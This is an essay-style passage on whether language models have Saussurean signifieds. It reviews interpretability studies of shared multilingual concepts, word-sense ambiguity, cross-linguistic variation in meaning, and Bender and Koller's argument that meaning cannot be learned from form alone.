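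The test was lenient because many English words can be more than one part of speech and Mickus accepted any match. Even the whole vocabulary would have scored 47%. A shared part of speech is also a weak sign of a shared paradigm. "Boy" and "sadness" are both nouns, but a speaker rarely has to choose between them in a sentence. The experiment supports the idea that p(t | c) describes which words can take a given place, but it doesn't show how finely the models distinguish the meanings of those words.

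Mickus leaves out models trained with human feedback, such as ChatGPT, whose probabilities no longer reflect only what writers tend to put in a given context.

### Where the match with Saussure fails

Arseniev-Koehler identifies three assumptions that word vectors can share with structuralism: that meaning is relational, that it forms a coherent system beneath varied usage, and that it can be studied as it stands at one moment. She adds that the fit depends on the researcher, because someone who uses vectors only to measure meaning needn't believe that meaning consists of relations. The assumption of coherence is weaker in newer models, which compute a contextual vector for each use of "bank" instead of a single vector for all its uses.

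A more basic difference is that Saussure's system belongs to langue, while a corpus is a record of parole. If someone adds a shelf of cookbooks to the French corpus and the counts for *mouton* change from (40, 20) to (40, 80), its cosine with "sheep" falls from 0.92 to 0.49 and its cosine with "mutton" rises from 0.53 to 0.93, even though the French language hasn't changed. Mutual information would correct part of this by allowing for how common plate contexts are, but it can't separate facts about the language from other facts about the corpus. Sahlgren's model put the boy Noni close to "knife" because of one story. In a study that Arseniev-Koehler describes, the gender associations of occupations in word vectors correlated at around 0.9 with the proportion of women in those jobs. This is useful to a sociologist, but it is mostly information about society, not about English.

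Similarity is also different from opposition. "Good" and "bad" can both come before "news", so simple models give them similar vectors, and Sahlgren acknowledges that such models can't distinguish synonyms from opposites. Differences between vectors may represent opposition better. The difference between "man" and "woman" is often similar to the difference between "king" and "queen", and researchers use such differences to place other words on a scale from masculine to feminine. But Arseniev-Koehler reports that these scales match people's ratings much more closely for gender than for race. Some oppositions are also unequal. In Hjelmslev's analysis of English case, the genitive in "John's book" has one specific function, whereas the plain form "John" can serve almost any function, including that of the genitive in "the book of John". Cosine similarity can't represent this imbalance because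 it is the same in both directions.

For Harris, a word either belongs to a class or doesn't. Mickus notes that a language model instead makes some words more likely members than others. This graded membership may suit Saussure better than it suits Harris, because it is closer to the indefinite series of associations that Saussure described.

The models also start with units that Saussure thought a linguist had to discover. Someone who hears an unfamiliar language can't tell where one word ends and the next begins. Word2vec receives text already divided into words, and larger models receive tokens. Gastaldi argues that this division contains a good deal of linguistic information, so the material the models learn from is less raw than it seems. He also points out that the method doesn't depend on words. The English letters *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* and *u* have similar neighbours, so a table of letters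 and their neighbours could separate vowels from consonants, though someone would still have supplied the letters as units.

Harris separated distribution from meaning, which leaves open why the distribution of forms should reveal anything about meaning. Gastaldi finds an answer in Saussure's claim that a language divides sound and thought together. A learner of English may notice the difference between "plead" and "bleed" because one word goes with courtrooms and the other with wounds. If the divisions among signifiers and those among signifieds help produce each other, an analysis of forms will pick up traces of the divisions among signifieds.

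This explains how the method can work, but a trace of a boundary doesn't necessarily show what lies on either side of it. Gastaldi and Pellissier observe that structuralists need two sets of syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations, one among signifiers and one among signifieds, because a single set can't determine everything relevant about a unit. A model trained only on text directly receives only the relations among signifiers, so any relations among signifieds have to come from patterns in those.

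### If one word changes, do they all?

If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, changing one word should change the meaning of every other. Two people with slightly different vocabularies would then never mean the same thing by "sheep", and nobody could learn a new word without changing the meanings of all the old ones. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this a well-known objection to holism, the view that meanings depend on a whole system. Distributional models seem to be an extreme case because, as Sahlgren says, an entirely different set of data produces an entirely different model.

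The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod and colleagues reply that the relative distances between words matter in a vector space, not their absolute positions. Swapping the field and plate columns in the table above changes every vector, but the cosines are still 0.92, 0.53 and 0.15. Similarly, two runs of word2vec on the same corpus can start with different random numbers and produce quite different vectors, while the distances between words remain similar.

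Stine and Deitrick (2025) make this idea precise in *The Differential Meaning of Models*. Given a way of representing a set of words and a measure of distance, they define the meaning of the set as the distances between all pairs of words. Two representations are equivalent for those words if they give the same distances, so models can be compared without matching the 300 numbers of one with those of another.

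Relative distances can change too, but usually not all at once or by the same amount. If "mutton" occurs once more in a plate context, its cosine with "sheep" falls only from 0.149 to 0.144. But a word that has occurred only once, in a field context, has a cosine of almost 1 with "sheep", and one occurrence in a plate context reduces it to 0.74. The vectors of established words are therefore fairly stable, while those of new words can change a lot. This seems similar to language learning, where one more example can transform a person's understanding of a word they have met only once.

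This answers the claim that any change would make communication impossible, provided that people can communicate with similar but not identical meanings. The study of finches and politicians suggests that they often do, but it doesn't show how similar two systems need to be or which words to compare. Two English models contain the same word forms, so a researcher can compare the distance from "sheep" to "mutton" in both. To compare an English model with a French one, the researcher first has to find out which words correspond.

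Stine and Deitrick also accept that the distances depend on the researcher's choice of representation and measure. The cosine of "sheep" and "mutton" was 0.15 with raw counts, and 0 with mutual information and no negative values. Neither figure is the true distance between the two English words, and Saussure's theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

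## Whether models separate meanings from word forms

A program could predict text by tracking word forms alone, or it could develop internal states that function as concepts. Three tests help distinguish these possibilities. If a model has signifieds, different signifiers that share a meaning, such as "flower" and French *fleur*, should produce nearly the same state. A signifier with more than one sense, such as "bank" for a riverside or a lender, should produce a different state for each sense. Changing a state should also change what the model writes, because a state that doesn't affect the output isn't functioning as a concept.

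### Several words, one state

Most researchers have looked for shared states across languages, because synonyms within one language would be too easy a test. "Sofa" and "couch" occur near the same English words, so even a simple table of neighbouring words gives them similar vectors. "Flower" and *fleur* are a harder pair because they occur near words from different languages.

A language model starts with a vector for each token, and each layer of the model adds something to that vector. After the last layer, it converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

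Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used a method called the logit lens, which applies that final conversion at every layer to show which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. They tested Meta's Llama 2 (2023), whose training text was about 90% English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* with the translation missing. They ran such prompts for 139 Chinese words and did similar tests in German, French and Russian.

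In the first half of the layers, the lens showed neither the Chinese word nor the English one, and the predictions were close to random. Around the middle, the English word "flower" became much more likely. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, as its probability rose sharply in the last five layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. They preferred this to the more obvious explanation, that the model translates into English first. The logit lens can't easily separate the two explanations, because it expresses every state as a word. Even a state that belonged to no language would come out as the nearest word, which would often be English in a model trained mostly on English.

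Several of the same researchers ran a more direct test in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). They reasoned that if Llama 2 had a separate concept of a book for each language, it couldn't use an average of several of those concepts. They averaged the model's states for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Then, while the model was translating "lemon" from French into Chinese, they replaced its state for "lemon" with that average.

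The model produced the Chinese word for "book" and gave it a higher probability than when the researchers used a state from a single language. Averaging across different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability. The researchers got similar results with six other models. Llama 2 could also write a definition from an averaged state about as well as it could from the word itself.

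This is good evidence that the states for "book" have a lot in common, but it doesn't show that they are identical. If the German and Spanish concepts of a book differed a little, their average would still be recognisably about books.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for shared concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Single units inside a model are hard to interpret because they usually take part in many unrelated calculations, so the researchers trained a stand-in for part of the model, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a small share of texts, and many respond to something a person can name, such as smallness or a request for an opposite.

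Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. But only 10 of the 27 mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language, so the three calculations were similar but not the same.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared whole paragraphs with their translations. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. For example, if each version activated 100 features and 60 were common to both, the overlap would be 60 out of 140, or 43%. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference between the models was especially large for Chinese paired with English or French. Chinese doesn't share an alphabet with either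 language, so similar spelling can't explain the difference. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages.

Given that advantage, shared states might exist only because English dominates the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, and one additional model received no English. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. With five languages, a feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores about 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

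Scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture, including the one without English. A model with only four layers didn't show this pattern, which seems to require some depth. Determiners, such as "the", remained largely specific to each language. Other parts of grammar are more widely shared. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found features for number, gender and tense that were shared across languages in two larger models.

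Shared states don't appear in every model. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared English with Mandarin and found almost no sharing beyond chance in GPT-2, a 2019 model trained mainly on English, but more in multilingual models from the Llama and Qwen families. We would expect this, since a model that has hardly learned Mandarin has no Mandarin meanings to share.

None of these experiments shows how a model connects the languages. Ordinary training text contains translations and bilingual pages, which presumably help. In the comparison of *mouton* with "sheep" and "mutton", someone had to supply the correspondences between French and English contexts. A large multilingual model seems to learn many such correspondences from its training text.

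### One word, several states

Word2vec gives each spelling a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to a river or to money. Millière lists this among the main limitations of such models. A small table of counts shows the effect. If "bank" occurs 60 times near words about money and 20 times near words about rivers, its row is (60, 20). "Lender" has the row (30, 0) and "shore" has (0, 30). The cosine of "bank" with "lender" is 0.95, compared with 0.32 for "shore", because the vector mixes the two senses and the more common one dominates. Separate rows for the two senses, (60, 0) and (0, 20), would match "lender" and "shore" perfectly, but the program has no basis for separating them because both senses have the same spelling.

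Modern language models get around this with a mechanism called attention. The model calculates three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of each token it can draw on, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

new vector = old vector + sum of (weight × value)

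Suppose that a vector has two numbers, one for money and one for rivers, and that "bank" starts at (3, 1). In "the river bank", the token "river" might have a weight of 0.8 and a value of (−2, 4), while the other tokens contribute almost nothing. The new vector is (3 − 1.6, 1 + 3.2), or (1.4, 4.2), which is mostly about rivers. In "the savings bank", if "savings" has the same weight and a value of (2, −1), the new vector is (4.6, 0.2), so the same signifier has a different contextual vector in each phrase. Real models repeat this through many layers and use thousands of numbers per token, which seldom have such simple interpretations.

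Most current models compute each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. So in "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" can't reflect the word "river", but the vectors for "river" and the words after it can reflect both.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) follows the vectors of ambiguous words through three models. It uses about 160 pairs of sentences for words with unrelated meanings, such as the animal "bear" and the verb "bear", and about 90 for words that have gained a newer sense, such as "mouse" and "cloud". The table gives the typical distance between the two vectors of a word with unrelated meanings, where 0 means they point the same way.

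| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two vectors became less similar in the middle layers and then somewhat more similar near the end, even though the model's predictions for the next word kept growing further apart. A high cosine similarity in the late layers therefore doesn't show that a model treats two uses of a word alike.

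These distances are hard to connect with word senses. As a check, Scott and colleagues measured how far the vector for "cat" moved between "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat", and it moved much less than the vectors for the ambiguous words. But the ambiguous words appeared in quite different sentences, and any word's vector changes when the words before it change. A better check would compare "bank" in two different sentences about money. Also, in one of the study's examples, "The bank of the river was muddy", nothing before "bank" indicates which sense is meant.

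Small words can be ambiguous too, as when "may" gives permission in "you may leave" but expresses a possibility in "it may rain". *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on such uses of "may" and "must". Larger models distinguished the senses much better when they received more of the conversation. Without helpful context, the models tended toward the sense more common in their training text. People have a similar bias, even with phrases such as "do a John Travolta". Small models trained on an amount of text closer to what a child hears did worse.

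Models can also learn ambiguity that no natural language has. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) trained models on language with new ambiguous words and new, more abstract words. The models used context to separate the senses of the ambiguous words, but left the abstract ones unspecific. That seems right, because someone who says "animal" need not have either a dog or a cat in mind. Overall performance didn't suffer, but the models got worse at producing ambiguous words as the ambiguity increased.

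Coinages are a different problem, because a word that was once new may now be common in a model's training data. The computer "mouse" began as a fresh metaphor, but it appears in countless texts used to train today's models. OpenAI's researchers came closer to testing new words in their 2020 report on GPT-3. They told the model that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and asked for an example sentence. GPT-3 wrote about an excited little sister who started doing "crazy farduddles". This task is still easier than interpreting "do a Nancy King", because GPT-3 was given a definition.

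Metonymy would also need a different kind of experiment. When a waiter says table five wants the bill, "table" has no established second sense that its vector could move towards. A researcher would have to check whether the model goes on to treat table five as people who can pay or complain.

### Whether meanings exist before interpretation

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026), in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, argue that no fixed assignment of meanings to a model's internal states can fully explain how it interprets ambiguous words. They borrow a test from quantum physics. They gave models sentences with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", and told each copy of the model to be someone in particular, such as a bus driver or a foreign surgeon. They recorded each reading as +1 or −1, depending on which of the word's two main senses the model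 chose. With A and A′ as two of these roles and B and B′ as two others, they calculated:

S = E(A, B) − E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′)

E is the average product of the readings under two roles. If every role has a reading that doesn't depend on the role it is paired with, S must lie between −2 and 2. If we write the four readings as a, a′, b and b′, each +1 or −1, then S is the average of a(b − b′) + a′(b + b′). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the expression always equals 2 or −2.

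The researchers ran about 32,700 trials on 32 models. S was outside these limits in 36% of the usable combinations of model, words and settings (577 of 1,621). They conclude that a meaning forms when the model interprets the words.

The conclusion is too strong. A result above 2 shows that some assumption behind the limit has failed, but not which one. The copies of the model shared no information, so one copy couldn't influence another. But each copy read both ambiguous words in the same sentence, so ordinary effects of context could make its reading of "bank" depend on "bat". The results also clustered around 2, and there were only ten trials for each setting.

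The experiment examined models' answers, not their internal states. Even if its conclusion were right, it would rule out only states that mean the same thing in every context, and contextual vectors don't need to do that. The conclusion would be more of a problem for researchers who give a feature one label and expect it to apply everywhere. Agostino and colleagues also found that changing the order of the two words often changed how a model interpreted them, so a model's choice of sense can depend on details that ought not to matter.

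### Whether the states affect the output

Researchers often look for information in a model by training a small program, called a probe, to read it from the model's vectors. A probe might learn to tell from the vector for "bank" whether a sentence is about rivers. But this doesn't show that the model uses the information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's output changes.

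Activation patching is one way to test whether an internal state contributes to a model's output. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy an internal state from one run into the same layer of the other, and let that run continue. If the output changes in the way they would predict from the copied state, the state contributes to the output.

Dumas and colleagues used patching to find out at which layers Llama 2 determines the output language and at which it determines the concept. The model translated "book" from German into Italian in one run and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. They copied the last token's state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

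| Where they copied the state | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| Layers 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| Layers 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying an early state from a run translating "book" into Italian to a run translating "lemon" into Chinese changed nothing. A state from the middle carried the choice of Italian but not yet the concept of a book, so the model translated "lemon" into Italian. Later states carried both. Replacing the states of the word to be translated instead produced "book" in Chinese. This suggests that the concept and the language are separable in the model, since each can change without the other.

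Lindsey and colleagues intervened on features instead of whole states. They replaced the features for "opposite" in the French and Chinese prompts with the features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. To get synonyms, they had to make the new features six times as strong as usual, though the effect began at about four times in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot". They could also change the language of the answer without changing the question.

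These results are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and it relies on a stand-in that copies the real model imperfectly. But the interventions changed the real model's output, so flaws in the stand-in can't account for those effects.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed only the internal features that several languages share, the accuracy of classifiers for grammatical categories fell to near chance in all the languages tested. They also used these features to make precise changes to a model's translations.

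The evidence for word senses is weaker. Scott and colleagues copied the state of an ambiguous word from one sentence into another and looked at the ten likeliest next tokens. In the late layers, about 95% of these matched the sentence the state came from, which was almost inevitable because little computation remains after those layers. The middle layers are more informative, because 66% to 79% already matched there for words with unrelated meanings. But the copied state carries more than the word's sense. "Bear" in "the grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear" differs in grammar as well as meaning, and the difference in grammar alone would change the likely next tokens.

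For simple, common words, then, models have states that different signifiers share and that affect what the models write. These states can reasonably be called concepts in a limited, functional sense, but that does not settle whether they are signifieds.

### Why a shared concept isn't a signified

For Saussure, *mouton* and "sheep" differ in value because English also has "mutton". If one state in a model represents both *mouton* and "sheep" in the same way, that state leaves out what he thought most important about them. The more fully a model uses one state for many languages, the less that state resembles a signified.

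How serious this is depends on how much word meanings differ between languages. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) measured this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages by comparing each word's neighbours in word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. In English, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of those three words are further from *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.

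For each pair of languages, the researchers listed a word's closest neighbours in one language and looked up their translations. They calculated how well the word's similarities to its neighbours correlated with the similarities between their translations, did the same in the other direction, and averaged the two scores. A score near 1 means the word and its translation have the same pattern of neighbours. This is close to comparing two words by their value, although the translations still have to come from a dictionary.

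Words for numbers, times and close relatives matched best across languages, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. The method is noisy, and even when the team compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average was only 0.53. Against that baseline, "dog" matches fairly well, unlike "branch".

"Aunt" translates better than "branch", even though anyone can point to a branch. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to how the words are structured. A few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close relatives, and counting organises the words for numbers even more tightly. This fits Saussure's view of meaning, since the meanings that matched best are those that depend most obviously on their place among other words. They match because many languages organise them in similar ways.

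Languages also had better-matching meanings when their speakers had similar cultures, when they were close together, and when they had a common history. These factors accounted for about 36% of the variation. The study found similar results with film subtitles, so the differences don't come only from what people choose to write about in an encyclopedia. However, its measure correlated only moderately with people's judgements (0.33 for 201 Dutch and English pairs). Its vectors also merge the senses of each word. Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week", which lowers its score even if Hungarians think of seven much as anyone else does.

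Studies disagree about which kinds of meaning vary most across languages. Thompson and colleagues found no relation between how concrete a word is and how well it matched across languages. Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) used multilingual models to compare words for nature and motion with words for social and cultural matters in 81 languages. The difference was tiny, and it reversed when the researchers classified the words differently.

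Some differences are in a word's associations. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* gives the example of the rose, which suggests romance in some languages but not in others. Saussure might not have counted such associations as part of the signified, which certainly includes the boundary between *mouton* and neighbouring words. No large study of this kind has yet measured such boundaries directly.

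### Whether models keep the differences between languages

A multilingual model could keep a separate pattern of relations for each language, or it could impose one pattern on all of them. In the terms Stine and Deitrick suggest, the question is whether the distances among French words in a model differ from those among their English translations.

Training on a second language changes how a model relates English words. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same design, some only on English and others also on Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They then looked at where English concepts fell between pairs of opposites. For example, brides in China traditionally wear red, so a model also trained on Chinese might place "wedding dress" nearer to "red" than to "white".

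To compare two models, the researchers rotated one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common words. Rotation leaves the distances within each model unchanged. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other concepts along 50 contrasts. As a baseline, they measured how much English-only models differ when they start from different random numbers.

The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons. On average, the difference was largest in the middle layers. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language. No comparison could match both the amount of English and the total amount of training, because the bilingual models also had to learn a second language. The effect appeared whichever of the two the researchers held constant, so neither can fully explain it. When languages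 share states, each seems to affect the values of the other's words.

Models can also give a word in another language a meaning that only its English counterpart has. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, give the example of a model that used French *cravate* ("necktie") for something that ties trees together, which is a sense of English "tie" but not of *cravate*. They took the 100 English words with the most senses in a standard database and had a model translate each into nine languages. They asked 16 models for five meanings of every translated word, and another model checked the answers against dictionaries.

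Between 20% and 41% of the meanings were wrong, depending on the model. English dictionaries supported about 70% of the wrong ones. Spanish, Hindi and Japanese generally had more errors than German or Italian.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Many words don't have five meanings, so the task forced models to invent some. The English words were also chosen for having many senses, so a wrong guess could easily match one by accident. The checking model agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time, and the systems it checked date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the *cravate* example is hard to explain without some influence from English, because French speakers have no reason to extend the word to trees.

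Models sometimes confuse meanings because two words are spelled the same. Dutch *slim* means "clever", so the word is one signifier with different signifieds in Dutch and English. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) tested such words in models trained on both languages. When a word had a single entry in the vocabulary, its vectors stayed similar across the two languages even if its meanings were different, although the vectors for the surrounding context differed. Giving the word a separate entry in each language made its vectors less similar. The shared signifier therefore made the model represent two signifieds as more alike, which should not happen in a model that separates meaning from form.

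Other results show that models keep some relations specific to one language. In one of the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, Arabic features connected *qalb* ("heart") with its older sense of change, a connection that English "heart" lacks. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that a small Qwen model represents different pairs of languages nearly independently, and that the remaining overlap follows known relationships between languages.

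These findings may be compatible if different layers do different work. The middle layers could hold concepts that many languages share, while the last layers apply the boundaries of the language the model is writing in. A model that writes good French has to distinguish *bois* from *forêt* somewhere. The shared states would then resemble the rows of Haspelmath's table of trees and forests, and the later layers would supply the columns. Saussure would have objected that the rows are not signifieds. However, on the weak reading of his theory of value, a word also needs something to be exchanged for, and a shared concept could fill that role, though it has no role on the strong reading.

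The experiments on shared concepts can't yet confirm this account, because they mostly used words that are easy to translate. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test words such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Averaging is also a poor way to look for differences between languages, since it tends to cancel them out. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tries to use the models' vectors to find lexical gaps, which it defines as concepts for which a language has no single word.

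*Mouton* would make a better test. Researchers could take the model's internal state for the word from a French sentence about grazing, and then from one about dinner, and copy each into a run that is producing an English translation. If the outputs are "sheep" and "mutton" respectively, the model has used context to divide *mouton* into finer concepts than French has words for. They could then look for anything that still links the two uses when the model writes in French. If they found only the spelling, the model would have the concepts of a sheep and of its meat, but not the signified of *mouton*.

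## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from form alone

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives and whatever its design. Their argument starts from the training data, while the experiments on shared states test for concepts in trained models.

### How Bender and Koller define meaning

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Saussure's signifier is an impression in the mind, so it isn't quite the same thing, but the written words a model learns from fit their definition.

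Meaning, for them, is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents. Of all the possible pairs of an expression and an intent (E × I), M contains only those in which someone can use the expression to evoke the intent. "Open the window!" goes with the intent of getting someone to open a window. "It's stuffy in here" can go with the same intent, or with the intent of simply commenting on the air. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The intent may concern a physical thing, a bank account or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.

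Bender and Koller distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same across all the uses of an expression:

C ⊆ E × S

C pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, a member of S. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits their intent. The hearer recovers that meaning, then uses what they know about the situation and speaker to infer the intent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this to the distinction, common among Grice's followers, between what words mean and what a speaker means by them.

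Bender and Koller leave open what a conventional meaning is, except that it must have an interpretation, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. A signified that consists only of its differences from other signifieds would not meet this requirement. On the strong reading of Saussure, a language model could therefore have signifieds without having learned C.

### The octopus and its predecessors

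In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a manual for arranging Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, he follows the manual, and his answers convince native speakers that he knows the language. As Havlík (2023) explains in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Searle concluded that such a system only simulates understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. He called the problem of connecting symbols to anything other than more symbols the symbol grounding problem.

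Searle assumes that the answers from the room are perfect. Bender and Koller think that a system trained only on form would eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding, and they tell a story to show how.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

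O can handle small talk, because those replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it couldn't follow the instructions. But it may have noticed that B answered similar messages about mangoes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think O would have nothing useful to say.

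Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data include the programs but not what they do. Someone then asks the model to run a program and give the output. In a similar test, a model trains on English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photos, and then has to say how many dogs in a photo are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but their point is that the unfairness comes from the training data, which don't connect the code to what it does or the English text to the photos.

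The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. No learner can acquire a relation from one side of it.

If all three are true, a language model can't learn meaning. Many researchers must reject at least one. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, knew of no definitive reason why future models couldn't achieve understanding.

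### Does meaning have to involve something outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that a word gets its meaning from its referent. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "aphid-sized accordion" is meaningful even though nobody has made one. A treaty is also distinct from the paper it is written on, since it remains valid if the paper burns.

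Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, or stamps that exist only online. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, yet people can see that they would count as stamps. They think this is because "postage stamp" has a place in a wider mental theory in which, roughly, someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

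Philosophers call this a concept's conceptual role, the part it plays in relation to other concepts. Another example is the equation "force equals mass times acceleration", which relates its three terms without fully defining any of them. Most people who use it couldn't say much about what mass ultimately is. If meaning is conceptual role, a model could have some meaning if its internal states are related in the right ways. To find out, researchers would have to examine those states, because the training data wouldn't settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others.

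Their examples weaken the first premise less than they seem to. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intents, not referents, and they allow intents about hypothetical worlds, so a tiny imaginary accordion isn't a counterexample. Conceptual roles belong to thoughts, which are also outside language. The real disagreement is over whether a model's own states could replace a speaker's intents. Bender and Koller say they couldn't. One reason they give is that the states have no interpretation, which depends on how they define meaning. They also say the states aren't enough to build a coconut catapult, which depends on what models turn out to be able to do.

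Explaining meaning by conceptual role has the same difficulty as the strong reading of Saussure. The roles of "payment", "letter" and "delivery" involve more concepts in turn. The example shows that no particular kind of object fixes the concept of a stamp, but not that the whole network of concepts could do without contact with objects, since people who explain stamps in this way have paid for things and opened letters.

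Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object to treating meaning and understanding as single things. If someone carrying a heavy box calls out "door!", a hearer who answers "yes, it is" has understood the word but not the request. Another hearer might take the box instead of opening the door, misreading the literal request but meeting the speaker's need. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish structural understanding of how words go together from the abilities to recognise a door, grasp what someone wants and carry out an instruction. They credit text-only models with structural understanding, but accept that these models couldn't recognise a real door or open it.

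They also draw an odd consequence from Bender and Koller's definition of understanding as retrieving intents. A scripted program that books restaurant tables might sort each reply into one of a few intents. By this definition, it would understand more than a language model that does nearly as well as people on reading tests. Bender and Koller could answer that choosing from a programmer's list isn't the same as finding out what someone means, but they would then have to explain what more retrieval involves.

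It is a little unfair to charge Bender and Koller with treating meaning as one thing, because they separate conventional meaning from intent and deny that models can learn either. But their conclusion depends largely on how they define meaning. It could still be true if a model had signifieds but no intents, even though such a model would represent meaning in the most modest sense.

### What else text contains

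What people mean affects what they write, and Sahlgren and Carlsson infer that a learner can pick up these effects from text. They suggest that if O, the octopus, had spent 20 years connected to a transatlantic internet cable, it might have something reasonably creative to say about sticks and bears.

Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant. People constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many messages with their replies. But besides memorising everything or grasping people's intents, a program can learn a rule that covers new cases, just as a child who has learned to add can do sums that nobody has shown her.

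Text may also contain records of what its expressions do. For example, programmers write tests such as "assert add(2, 3) == 5", which states what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably acquire the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if the learner's developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This condition seems too restrictive, because a model that predicts the "5" in many different tests must find some way to get the results right, and nobody needs to tell it that the lines are tests. Bender and Koller define a Java program's meaning as a function from inputs to outputs, so these lines contain samples of the meaning itself.

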